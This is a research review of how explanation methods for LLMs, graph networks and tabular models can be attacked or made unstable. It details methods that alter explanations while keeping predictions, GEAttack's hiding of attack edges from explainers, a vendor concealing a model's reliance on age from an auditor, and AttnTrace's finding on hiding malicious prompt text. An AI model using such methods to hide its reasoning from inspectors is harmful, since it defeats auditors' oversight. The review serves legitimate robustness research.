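*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention models give to misspelled words. When 30% of words had adjacent letters swapped, those words received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B but only 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues say the fragments of misspelled words attract a disproportionate share of attention, but at this typo rate that description fits Qwen better than Llama, whose 17% is well below the 30% of words with typos.

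Much of this attention seems useful. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell further. When they forced the attention pattern from the clean text onto the misspelled one, accuracy on maths problems dropped significantly in three of four models. These tokens apparently help the models reconstruct the intended word, so an explainer's high scores for them may be correct.

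These experiments can't show that explanations are fragile, because the answers often changed too. Swapping letters in a tenth of the words cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the maths problems from 85% to 57%. Even GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning, fell from an average accuracy of 91% to 82% across four benchmarks when a tenth of the words had a keyboard typo.

A researcher can separate the effect of token splitting from that of misspelling by keeping every character of the text and changing only where the tokens begin and end. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, did this with OLMo-2-7B and found that new token boundaries shifted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. During training, the average shift settled in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. Applied to an explainer,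 this method would give a clean test of fragility, because a change in wording could not explain any change in the scores.

The results would probably depend on how the model was trained. According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 could not write sensible continuations of text split into single characters, while versions trained to follow instructions did much better. RoBERTa's sensitivity to misspellings is therefore a poor guide to current chat models.

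Typos and synonyms are hard to compare in these models too. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that, at a rate of 5%, keyboard typos changed GPT-2's output about four times as much as synonyms did. But the rate is a share of characters for typos and of words for synonyms. Changing 5% of characters at random alters about 23% of five-letter words, which could account for much of the difference.

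### Has anyone attacked the explanations of a large language model?

In this section, only Atmakuri and colleagues attacked text explanations in the sense used so far. Pramanik and colleagues, Sengupta and colleagues and *Beyond Unsafe Detection* measured the effect of ordinary rephrasing. The typo studies measured internal processing and accuracy. Chan and colleagues also ran an attack, but it used gradients to choose replacement tokens meant to make the model predict the text badly, without taking attributions into account.

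A search of preprints found no 2026 attack that optimises edits against token attributions in a large language model, though it may have missed one. The nearest result is from *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention weights to find the text in a prompt that caused a malicious output. *AttnTrace* reports that it was difficult to optimise malicious text that would still cause the output but receive little attention. That attack produces a new output and hides its cause, whereas an attack on explanations changes the apparent cause without changing the output.

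*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) keeps the prediction fixed, but it attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and manipulates maps of the important image regions. For text explanations in large models, the rephrasing tests give only a rough minimum for how much an attacker could change the explanation, since choosing the worst of many paraphrases should change it at least as much as taking the first one.

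## How can two changed edges give a graph prediction a different explanation?

Two changed edges can alter the scores of many other edges, because a graph network mixes each node's information with that of its neighbours before the explainer scores anything. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that, in molecules with five-edge explanations, two well-chosen flips removed 69.9% of those edges from the explanations, compared with 26.1% for random flips. Some of that change comes from how they count it, and some may be a correct response to a changed graph.

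### How an edge gets its score

GNNExplainer (Ying et al.) learns a mask value for each edge by gradient descent, with two penalties. One grows with the sum of the mask values, and the other discourages values near 0.5, so most values end up close to 0 or 1. GNNExplainer can also learn a mask for node features, but the attacks in this section change only edges.

PGExplainer uses one small neural network to score every edge. To explain the class of node *v*, it gives the edge between nodes *i* and *j* the score

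$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\,z_j;\,z_v]\big)$$

MLP is the small network, and each *z* is the list of numbers that the classifier has computed for a node. When PGExplainer explains the class of a whole graph, it leaves out *z<sub>v</sub>*. During training, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* turns the scores into edge weights with a random number ε between 0 and 1:

$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

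The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the temperature τ is small, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, and an edge with a score of 2 gets a weight near 1 in about 88% of draws. The weight still varies smoothly with the score, so gradient descent can find scores that preserve the prediction.

Adding an edge at node *i* changes *z<sub>i</sub>*, and therefore the score of every edge at *i*. Adding one near *v* can change *z<sub>v</sub>*, which affects all the scores. Both attacks below target graph convolutional networks, which weight the message from *j* to *i* by 1/√((*d<sub>i</sub>*+1)(*d<sub>j</sub>*+1)), where *d* is a node's number of neighbours. Every existing message to *i* weakens by 13% if *i* goes from two neighbours to three, but by only 1% if it goes from 50 to 51.

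*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes a similar effect in graph networks that produce their own edge scores as explanations. When researchers weight the edges by the first scores and run the network again, the messages between nodes change, and so do the scores, even though the network's parameters stay the same.

### Attacking through the explainer's loss

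Li and colleagues assume that the attacker sees which edges the explainer selects but not their mask values. The attacker also knows the loss that the explainer minimises, but not the explainer's parameters. These assumptions would suit an online service that explains any graph a user submits, such as a tool for finding new uses for drugs. However, the loss includes the classifier's prediction on the masked graph, so to follow the loss's gradient, the attacker also needs the classifier's gradients, or many queries to estimate them.

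The edits must also meet the constraints described earlier, such as the test on node degrees and the ban on deleting explanatory edges. The loss-based attack looks for suitable flips by learning two masks while holding all the explanatory edges at a fixed value γ, set to 0.7:

$$\min_{M^D}\mathcal L(M^D)\big|_{M_S=\gamma}\qquad\qquad \max_{M^A}\mathcal L(M^A)\big|_{M_S=\gamma}$$

The mask *M<sup>D</sup>* covers the existing edges. Minimising the loss gives high values to the non-explanatory edges that most support the prediction, and these become candidates for deletion. The mask *M<sup>A</sup>* covers the missing edges. Maximising the loss gives high values to the edges that would work against the prediction most, and these become candidates for addition.

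With a budget of two flips, the attacker can delete two edges, add two, or do one of each. The attack builds one graph for each option from the top candidates and discards any that changes the prediction or fails the degree test. It then runs the explainer on the rest and keeps the graph whose explanation changed most.

### Simulating how the mask forms

An edge can strongly affect the loss without affecting the mask values of the explanatory edges, so the deduction-based attack targets those values directly. If every mask value were 0 or 1, the number of original explanatory edges still selected after the edit would equal the sum of their mask values. The attacker therefore tries to lower this sum.

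The explainer reaches its final mask by gradient descent. If the values start at zero and the learning rate is *r*, their final sum over the set *S* of explanatory edges is

$$\sum_{e\in S} m_e = -r\sum_{t}\sum_{e\in S}\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial m_e}\Big|_{t}$$

where *t* counts the steps. The attacker cannot see these steps, so Li and colleagues assume that all explanatory edges share one value α, which rises from 0. The inner sum is then the slope of the loss with respect to α. Adding up the slopes along the way gives, approximately, the difference between the loss at the end and the loss at the start. Because the end value is unknown, they average over *N* = 4 possibilities, β = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1:

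$$\sum_{e\in S} m_e \approx -\frac{r}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L\big|_{M_S=\beta_i}-\mathcal L\big|_{M_S=0}\Big]$$

Under this formula, the explanatory edges get high mask values if switching them on lowers the loss a lot. Suppose the loss is 1.0 with these edges off and 0.2 with them on, a reduction of 0.8. If the attacker adds an edge that lets the classifier predict the same class without them, the loss with them off might fall to 0.3, so switching them on would reduce it by only 0.1. The penalty on mask size can then outweigh this reduction, and the original edges drop out of the explanation.

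The attacker again learns one mask for deletions and one for additions, but now optimises the sum of the bracketed differences. The attacker deletes the edges that make the explanatory edges most useful and adds the edges that make them least useful, then compares the possible combinations as before.

The derivation is approximate because it replaces the sum over steps with a difference in loss. This assumes that α rises in equal steps, but gradient descent takes larger steps where the loss is steeper. The formula only needs to suggest good candidates, though, because the attack runs the real explainer before choosing among the combinations.

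On a laptop without a graphics processor, the attack took an average of 4 seconds per molecule and 147 seconds per node in the product network.

### What two flips achieved

Li and colleagues tested both attacks on GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, a similar explainer whose penalty pushes the mask values towards a preset level. The table shows the average share of the original explanatory edges that dropped out of the explanation, with each average taken over 40 correctly classified graphs or nodes.

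| Data | Explainer | Random flips | Loss-based | Deduction-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules: 2 flips, 5 explanatory edges | GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| | PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| | GSAT | 26.1% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| Online discussions: 2 flips, 10 explanatory edges | GNNExplainer | 33.3% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
| | GSAT | 26.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% |
| Product network: 10 flips, 25 explanatory edges | GNNExplainer | 21.1% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
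| | PGExplainer | 7.7% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| | GSAT | 11.9% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The attacks did much better than random flips, but the comparison favours them somewhat because they keep the best of several edited graphs, while the random baseline, as described, makes only one set of edits. On molecules, even random flips pushed 26 to 45% of the explanatory edges out of the explanation, so a fairer baseline would try three random sets of edits and keep the one that changes the explanation most.

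Added edges can also take places in the explanation. In the product network, ten added edges could fill ten of the explanation's 25 places and push out 40% of the edges originally there, without changing the order of the original edges. The explanations from PGExplainer and GSAT lost a smaller share of their edges, so these results don't establish that the attack reordered the original edges.

The results for molecules are stronger. Two added edges could account for at most 40 percentage points of the loss, so the remaining 25 to 30 points, more than one edge in five, must come from edges already in the graph. In the discussion graphs, added edges could account for at most 20 points of a loss of 48 to 57%.

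Variation between repeat runs accounts for little of the change. When Li and colleagues reran PGExplainer and GSAT five times on unedited graphs, both selected the same edges every time. GNNExplainer changed an average of 0.12 of its five edges for molecules. It varied more on the discussion graphs, where 1.8 of its ten edges (about 18%) changed without any edit, compared with 48% under attack.

The classifier's confidence also changed little on average, by less than 0.01 for molecules and at most 0.06 on any dataset. But these averages include the sign of each change, so increases and decreases can cancel out.

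Selecting a fixed number of edges may make explanations less stable. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports that the practice lowers the stability scores of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, because the top edges often don't connect to each other and disconnected selections agree less. Li and colleagues show some PGExplainer explanations that were connected before the attack and disconnected after it. If two edges have nearly equal scores at the cut-off, a tiny change can swap them, and a measure that only counts selected edges treats this the same as a complete reversal of their scores.

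### Other explainers, and an unknown loss

The edits also changed the explanations from four explainers that the attack had not targeted. CAM traces the prediction back through the network's layers, SA uses gradients, GraphSVX fits a simpler model based on Shapley values, and GEM trains a separate network to generate explanations. Across six datasets, their explanations lost 25 to 55% of their edges under the deduction-based attack, compared with 3 to 25% under random edge flips. On molecules, the losses were 37.5% for CAM, 53.5% for SA, 34.5% for GraphSVX and 39.5% for GEM.

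These explainers calculate their scores in very different ways, so the edits probably changed how the classifier uses the graph rather than just exploiting a quirk of one explainer. This makes the attack more general, but also makes it harder to say the new explanations are wrong.

Li and colleagues then removed the assumption that the attacker knows the loss. Their substitute loss adds the classifier's prediction error to the sum of the mask values. They describe this version as better or much better than both the random baseline and a second baseline that deletes the edges ranked just below the explanation.

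In the product network, PGExplainer lost 23.9% of its explanatory edges under the substitute attack, in which the attacker has to guess the loss, compared with 7.7% and 7.3% under the baselines. On molecules, however, it lost 49.0% under the substitute attack, 44.7% under random flips and 55.6% when the attacker deleted the next-ranked edges. Guessing the loss may therefore work no better than deleting the next-ranked edges, although the deletion attack requires seeing the mask values.

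### GXAttack: full access to the model and explainer

GXAttack is the white-box attack on PGExplainer from *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, which replaces yes-or-no flips with probabilities. With *P<sub>ij</sub>* for the probability of a flip between nodes *i* and *j*, it maximises

$$\sum_{c} p_c(G)\,\ln p_c(G') + \beta\left(1-\frac{M\cdot M'}{\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert M'\rVert}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\le B$$

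Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the classifier's probability for class *c*, *G* and *G*′ are the original and edited graphs, and *M* and *M*′ are their lists of edge scores. The first term rewards edits that preserve the class probabilities, and the second, with β = 0.1, rewards a low cosine similarity between the two explanations. The budget *B* is 15 flips in most tests.

All flip probabilities start at zero. At each step, the attack adds the flip probability *P<sub>ij</sub>* to the weight of a missing edge or subtracts it from the weight of an existing one. It runs the classifier and the explainer on this partly edited graph and moves the probabilities along the gradient. It then adjusts them so that each stays between 0 and 1 and the expected number of flips stays within the budget. After 100 steps, it samples the final graph.

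### Explanations with a known answer

Most real graphs have no agreed correct explanation that would show whether a changed explanation is better or worse than the original. The tests of GXAttack therefore use artificial networks with planted shapes, such as houses or circles, and treat the edges of the relevant shape as the correct explanation. Explanation accuracy is the number of correct edges that the explainer selects, divided by the total number of edges in the selection and the correct explanation, counting shared edges once. If each contains six edges, the accuracy is 5/7 = 0.71 when they share five edges and 3/9 = 0.33 when they share three.

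The table gives PGExplainer's accuracy on four of the seven networks. "Random, anywhere" means 15 random flips across the network, and "random, nearby" means randomly rewiring 16 edges around the node whose class PGExplainer explains.

| Network | Nodes | No edit | GXAttack | Average flips by GXAttack | Random, anywhere | Random, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 59 | 0.678 | 0.497 | 3.3 | 0.640 | 0.149 |
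| Syn2 | 299 | 0.641 | 0.375 | 5.6 | 0.638 | 0.045 |
| Syn6 | 492 | 0.306 | 0.217 | 5.9 | 0.306 | 0.013 |
| Syn7 | 1,018 | 0.429 | 0.287 | 7.0 | 0.429 | 0.020 |

Across all seven networks, GXAttack lowered explanation accuracy by 0.09 to 0.27 and changed at most 0.2% of the predicted labels. Tripling the number of gradient steps increased the drop on Syn2 from 0.27 to 0.36. The attack was less effective on nodes with many edges, which is consistent with an extra neighbour weakening existing messages less at such nodes.

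The 15 random flips are a weak baseline because they can fall on any of Syn2's 44,551 pairs of nodes, so few of them affect the part of the network that matters to a given prediction. Random rewiring nearby damaged the explanations far more than GXAttack did. The paper sets this result aside because the rewiring changed 16 to 27% of the labels, depending on the network.

But most nodes kept their labels, and their explanations must have become less accurate too. On Syn2, about 80% of nodes kept their labels, while explanation accuracy over all nodes averaged 0.045. Even if the nodes whose labels changed all scored zero, the rest would average only 0.045/0.80 = 0.056. However, the rewiring used almost three times as many edits as GXAttack and probably removed some of the correct edges. The missing comparison is with random edits near the node that are as few as GXAttack's and change neither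 the label nor the correct edges.

### Why the drop in accuracy overstates the damage

GXAttack's edits also lowered the accuracy of explainers it had not targeted. In one run on Syn2, GNNExplainer fell from 0.711 to 0.397, and SubgraphX, which searches for an important part of the graph, fell from 0.532 to 0.375. But an explainer that chooses edges at random also fell, from 0.170 to 0.096. Because its choices are random, the attack cannot have misled it, so something else must have lowered its score.

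The random explainer lost 44% of its accuracy on Syn2, almost as much as PGExplainer, which lost 46% in the same run. Across the six networks in this test, the random explainer lost 21 to 44% and PGExplainer lost 30 to 46%.

A likely cause is the rule that explainers select the top 25% of edges. Suppose a node has 24 edges in its neighbourhood and the explainer selects six, five of them correct. If the attack links the node to another region and its neighbourhood grows to 48 edges, the explainer must select 12. Even if it still finds the same five correct edges, its accuracy falls from 5/7 = 0.71 to 5/13 = 0.38. Deleting correct edges would have a similar effect. Selecting a fixed number of edges and banning the deletion of correct ones would remove both problems.

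The attack may also have given the classifier new evidence. Although the labels hardly changed, the probability of the predicted class moved by an average of 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the network. Among Syn2 nodes with an original confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average change was 0.35, and no labels changed. With only two classes, the confidence of these nodes could fall by at most 0.1 before the label changed, so it must have risen, to about 0.9 on average. If the added edges made the classifier more certain, a faithful explainer should assign them importance.

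This rise is surprising because the first term of the printed objective is highest when the probabilities stay the same. The program may instead compare the new probabilities with the predicted label alone, which would reward greater confidence. The attack's results also hardly changed when β varied from 0.000001 to 10. The search may therefore have succeeded mostly by strengthening the prediction, with little influence from the term that rewards a changed explanation.

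Cosine similarity almost reverses the accuracy results. It stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 under GXAttack, which suggests little damage. It was lower under random flips in six of the seven networks, although those flips hardly affected accuracy. Under random flips, it was 0.80 in the smallest network and 0.98 in the largest, so it seems to depend mainly on the size of the edit relative to the whole network. A similarity calculated only from edges near the node would be more useful.

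Even the known answers have limits, because they describe how the researchers built the network, which may differ from what the classifier learned. Explanations were about as accurate for wrongly classified nodes as for correctly classified ones. One would expect some difference if accuracy measured how well an explanation describes the classifier's reasoning.

### GEAttack: changing the prediction and hiding the cause

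It is easier to say what a correct explanation should contain when added edges cause a wrong prediction, because it should point to those edges. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, first confirmed that GNNExplainer often ranks such edges highly, so an inspector could use it to find an attack. They then designed GEAttack to change the prediction and keep the added edges out of the explanation. It minimises

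$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}(\hat A,\hat y)+\lambda\sum_{j} M^{T}_{ij}B_{ij}$$

The first term is low when the classifier gives the target node *i* the attacker's chosen label *ŷ* on the edited graph *Â*. The second term adds up the mask values of new edges at that node, since *B<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 for edges missing from the original graph and 0 otherwise. *M<sup>T</sup>* is the explainer's mask after *T* steps of gradient descent.

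The attack's inner loop explicitly simulates the steps by which the explainer learns its mask, whereas the deduction-based attack approximates them. An outer loop calculates how each possible new edge would affect both the final mask and the prediction. The attack then adds the best edge and repeats until it has added as many edges as the node originally had. It needs full access to the classifier.

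Fan and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of three networks, Citeseer and Cora, which link scientific papers by citations, and ACM. GEAttack changed every prediction as intended. To measure how visible the added edges were, the researchers used a ranking score that is higher when those edges appear nearer the top of the explanation.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA-T, attacks the prediction only | 46.6 | 43.4 | 38.2 |
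| Nettack, attacks the prediction only | 38.5 | 36.5 | 46.9 |
| Random edges | 39.2 | 34.2 | 36.7 |
| GEAttack | 36.1 | 35.6 | 24.4 |

On Citeseer and Cora, GEAttack's edges were only slightly less visible than Nettack's. The differences, 2.4 and 0.9 points, were smaller than the standard deviations of 3 to 5 points over five runs. The gain was clear on ACM. GEAttack's edges were also less visible to PGExplainer on Citeseer, scoring 16.5 compared with 23.1 for Nettack's, but random edges were even less visible, at 14.9. Random edges are easy to hide because they often have little effect on the prediction.

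Changing the prediction conflicts with hiding the edits if the attacker puts too much weight on hiding. On Cora, GEAttack changed every prediction when λ, the weight on hiding, was 20, but only 95% of them when it was 50. An attack that preserves the prediction avoids this conflict because its edits don't have to change the predicted class.

### Random noise and stability bounds

Before these attacks, researchers mostly tested graph explainers with random changes. According to *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, the study that introduced the explainer V-InFoR tested six explainers in two settings and found existing explainers fragile. In one setting, the researchers flipped 20% of the edges at random and kept the graphs whose prediction didn't change. In the other, they used an attack on up to 10% of the edges to change the prediction.

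Theory can limit how much some explanations change. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, derived such limits for three explainers. For plain gradients, with *x<sub>u</sub>* and *x<sub>u′</sub>* for a node's features before and after a change, the limit is

$$\lVert\nabla_{x_{u'}}f-\nabla_{x_u}f\rVert_p\le\gamma\,\lVert x_{u'}-x_u\rVert_p$$

The first limit includes a factor γ that grows with the size of the network's weights, and it covers changes to node features but not to edges. For GraphMASK, which learns which edges the classifier doesn't need, the limit depends on how much the classifier's internal description of the nodes changes. An added edge can change that description, but the theorem doesn't specify by how much. The third limit, for GraphLIME, applies to feature scores. None of the three gives the number of explanatory edges that two edge flips could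 replace.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed after they slightly altered a node's features and rewired its edges with a small probability. Each explainer selected the top quarter of features or edges, and the instability score is the normalised difference between the selections before and after the change.

| Explainer | Credit records | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
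| GraphMASK | 0.036 | 0.125 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.381 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.378 |

If the score is the share of edges whose status changes, two unrelated random selections of a quarter of the edges would differ by 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 on average. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were therefore about as unstable as random selection. This is hard to reconcile with the later attack experiments, where PGExplainer gave identical results on reruns and lost only 7.7% of its edges to random flips in the product network. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* also cites a 2023 benchmark, partly by the same researchers, that found PGExplainer the least unstable of the methods it tested. Implementation and data clearly have a large effect on stability, so a figure for one version of an explainer may not apply to another.

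A stable explanation can still be a poor one. On the network of research papers, GraphMASK was the most stable method but also the least faithful, by a measure that compares the classifier's output on the full input with its output on the part the method selected.

### Newer attacks and changes to node features

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no new attack on graph explanations that preserves the prediction, but it could not rule one out. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) is about defence. *ATEX-CF* (2026) combines attacks with counterfactual explanations, which show a small change that would alter the prediction, so the aim is to change the predicted class.

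The search also found no attack that edits node features, such as a user's profile or a product's description, to change the explanation while keeping the predicted class the same. Fan and colleagues left feature edits for future work. The nearest recent evidence is from *HiSE* (2026), which added meaningless features to the data and counted how many of them explainers ranked in the top 10 or 20. In many cases, GNNExplainer selected more of them than random choice would.

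That tests the effect of noise but doesn't search for the most damaging edit. Both attacks that preserve the prediction could be extended to features, since GNNExplainer already learns a feature mask. Numerical features could also be changed in small steps.

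## Can a small change to one table entry reorder the important features?

A small change to one table entry can reorder the important features without changing the decision, because many models for tables use sharp thresholds. In one example from census data, changing a person's age by at most about six years moved age from first to fifth in the importance ranking. It is less clear how often this happens, because most tests add random noise to numbers and few deliberately change categories such as job type.

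### A loan model with two thresholds

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has an income of at least 50 or savings of at least 10, both in thousands, and 0 (reject) otherwise. The explainer compares each applicant with a reference applicant who has an income of 40 and savings of 5, and so meets neither condition. As in the first section's lending example, income's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first, *v*(inc) − *v*(∅), and when it comes second, *v*(inc, sav) − *v*(sav). Here *v*(inc) is the output for the applicant's income with the reference applicant's savings, *v*(sav) is the output for the applicant's savings with the reference applicant's income, and *v*(∅) is the output for the reference applicant, which is 0.

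| Income, savings | *v*(inc) | *v*(sav) | *v*(inc, sav) | Income's score | Savings' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 49, 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, income gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. Two one-unit changes move all the credit from income to savings. The output is exactly 1 in every row, so a change in the model's confidence can't explain this shift.

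In this model, the first change only produces a tie. One change can reverse the order if the explainer scores the total points instead of the final decision, as software for tree models often does. Suppose an income of at least 50 earns 2 points, savings of at least 10 earn 3, and the lender approves anyone with at least 2 points. For an applicant with an income of 50, raising savings from 9 to 10 changes the score for savings from 0 to 3, while the score for income stays at 2. Savings moves from last place to first, but the total also rises from 2 to 5, so the case for approval has become stronger.

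### Why the scores jump

A decision tree asks a series of threshold questions, such as whether income is at least 50, and gives the same output to every row with the same answers. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are common in lending, combine many such trees. Their output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. An attacker therefore can't use the gradient to choose an edit. Integrated Gradients also fails, because it would add up zeros along the path from the reference applicant and give both columns a score of 0.

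The explanations also change in jumps. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) extend every threshold in a tree across the whole table to divide it into a grid. They prove that Shapley scores are constant within each grid cell if the explainer fills in missing columns from the data without regard to the known ones. Averaging over many reference applicants therefore changes the size of the jumps but doesn't make them gradual. The result doesn't cover explainers that fill in missing columns according to the known ones, because a change in income can then change the likely savings even within a grid cell.

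The choice of software can also affect which features rank highest. The original TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, uses the internal layout of the trees. Filom and colleagues built two trees that give the same output for every input, yet TreeSHAP ranked a different column first in each tree for at least 27% of the data. The newer default version avoids this problem by using a sample of reference rows.

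Smooth models do limit how far the scores can move. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the output changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. For Shapley values with missing columns filled in from reference data, their results give

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt d\;L\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

where *d* is the number of columns. No finite *L* exists for the loan model, because its output jumps. If each jump became a ramp one unit wide, *L* would be 1, and the limit for a one-unit change would be 2√2, or about 2.8. A complete swap of the two scores has a length of only 1.4, so even this smoother model could reverse its explanation without breaking the limit.

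Neural networks can have a similar problem when the explainer uses plain gradients. Networks that use the common ReLU unit are made of linear pieces, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the gradient changes abruptly from one piece to the next while the prediction barely changes.

### Tests that change the record

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for the nearby row whose explanation changed most relative to the change in input. This Lipschitz ratio has the same form as TEA's robustness constant for text. They explained random forests with LIME and SHAP on several standard datasets, moving each column by up to 0.1 and allowing 40 explanations per search. They concluded that most explainers, including these two, are not robust to small changes.

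This ratio is hard to interpret for a forest because it depends on how close the search gets to a threshold. In the loan model, moving savings from 9.999 to 10 changes the scores by an L2 norm of 0.71 over a distance of 0.001, which gives a ratio of about 700. Starting from 9.9999 would give about 7,000 for the same change in the explanation. The search also allows the prediction to change, although the paper discusses changes that have little or no effect on it.

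Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered small continuous changes meaningless for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, because its columns are categorical. They instead compared pairs of real records from a test set of about 600. Every record compared is therefore possible, but the search misses any damaging change that isn't in the data.

A later comparison, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), added random noise to rows and explained two simple models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME appeared the least robust of three explainers, although its explanations were the most accurate by two measures of similarity. SHAP was the most robust by the Lipschitz ratio but not by two measures based on the top five features. Some of LIME's instability probably comes from its own random sampling.

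Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to the definition of fragility used here, in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*. They trained neural networks on eight datasets and explained the networks' predictions with Integrated Gradients and two methods that pass scores backwards through the network, DeepLIFT and layerwise relevance propagation. For each record, they generated 100 altered versions and discarded those whose predicted class changed. Their robustness score is the average rank correlation between the original record's explanation and those of the remaining versions.

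They altered records in two ways. The first adds random noise to the numbers and sometimes switches a category at random, which can produce combinations unlike any in the data. The second moves the numbers slightly towards a typical record from a nearby group and sometimes copies that record's categories, so the altered record stays closer to the data.

Vascotto and colleagues combined the three explainers either by merging their rankings or by averaging their scores. The table shows the share of records with a robustness score below 0.8 under the second method.

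| Data | Numerical columns | Categorical columns | Below 0.8, merged rankings | Below 0.8, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 5 | 7 | 29.5% | 20.1% |
| Bank marketing | 5 | 9 | 27.7% | 39.0% |
| HELOC (credit) | 14 | 2 | 28.0% | 25.4% |
| White wine | 9 | 0 | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 21 | 98.8% | 100% |

On the other three datasets, all numerical, the shares were 15 to 26% with merged rankings and 0 to 31% with averaged scores. These figures come from averages over random changes, so an attacker would probably have a larger effect. But each altered version can differ in many columns at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of one entry.

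The mushroom result is striking because the network classified every training record correctly, and two other networks agreed with it on every test record. Vascotto and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed cut-off and would use 0.7 or 0.6 for this dataset. But it may also matter that the columns are categorical. Each column had a 15% chance of taking its category from the other record, so on average at most about three of the 21 changed. When a category changes, a different one-hot input with its own weights becomes active, so the new score need not resemble the old one.

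The Adult result provides much less evidence about the effect of changing categories. Each of the dataset's seven categorical columns had only a 5% chance of being copied, so at least 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of the altered versions kept all their original categories.

Vascotto and colleagues also found that explanations were more robust when the changes followed the data than when they were random. Part of this difference may arise because copying a category from a similar record often leaves it unchanged, while a random switch always changes it. A fair comparison would change the same number of categories with both methods.

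### Do attacked records have unusual explanations?

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposes using SHAP scores to detect altered records. For each class and column, the researchers find the lowest and highest SHAP scores among ordinary training records. They count an attacked record as abnormal if any of its scores falls outside that column's range for the predicted class. They test seven attack strategies against four tree-based models.

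These attacks change the prediction, so the check flags records whose explanations don't fit their new class. An attack that preserves the prediction would be harder to catch. In the loan example, approved applicants can have any of the three pairs of scores, so each column's normal range runs from 0 to 1 and all three rows pass the check.

The check can also raise false alarms when a class is small. The dataset of Twitter users has 115 columns and only 544 users labelled hateful. A new value has about a 2 in 545 chance of falling outside the range of 544 earlier ones. If the model used every column, an ordinary new record would therefore have about 0.4 abnormal scores on average.

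### Changing how a column is encoded

The age example comes from Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000, then explained one prediction twice, first using the person's exact age. For the second explanation, they divided the ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced the person's age with the median of its range. Age fell from first to fifth in importance, although the model, the explainer and the predicted class stayed the same.

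Data analysts often group ages in this way, but when the model is fixed, grouping amounts to editing the age entry. If ages run from 17 to 94, each range is about six years wide, so the edit changes an age by less than that. This is a single example, and the column that fell in the ranking is the one that was edited. A stricter test would edit another column and check whether age still fell.

Hwang and colleagues then searched for age ranges that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. They imagine a vendor who wants to hide from an auditor that its model relies on age. The vendor must keep the explanations faithful, which here means the scores still add up to the original decision. On the income data, 88.6% of explanations passed this test with two age ranges, and 94.6% passed with seven. The rest pointed to the opposite decision, which an auditor could notice by adding up the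 scores.

The paper describes this attack in two conflicting ways. Its experimental set-up keeps the model fixed, but its formal definition trains the model on the grouped ages. Under that definition, some of the change in attributions would come from having a different model.

In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues did retrain the model for each grouping, and age moved by as many as 20 places. The income data has only eight columns, so the ranking presumably counts each one-hot category as a separate feature. Counting categories separately makes large shifts easier and can also produce odd explanations. For example, a non-smoker might get credit twice, once because "smoker = no" is 1 and once because "smoker = yes" is 0.

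Merging categories can almost completely hide the importance of a sensitive column. When Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category in data on public health insurance, the importance of race fell close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched the original decision. They suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model on its own and that merging weakens it.

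### Attacks through the model or the reference data

Some of the best-known attacks on LIME and SHAP require control over the model or the reference data, which a lender has but an applicant doesn't. These attacks don't change the applicant's record.

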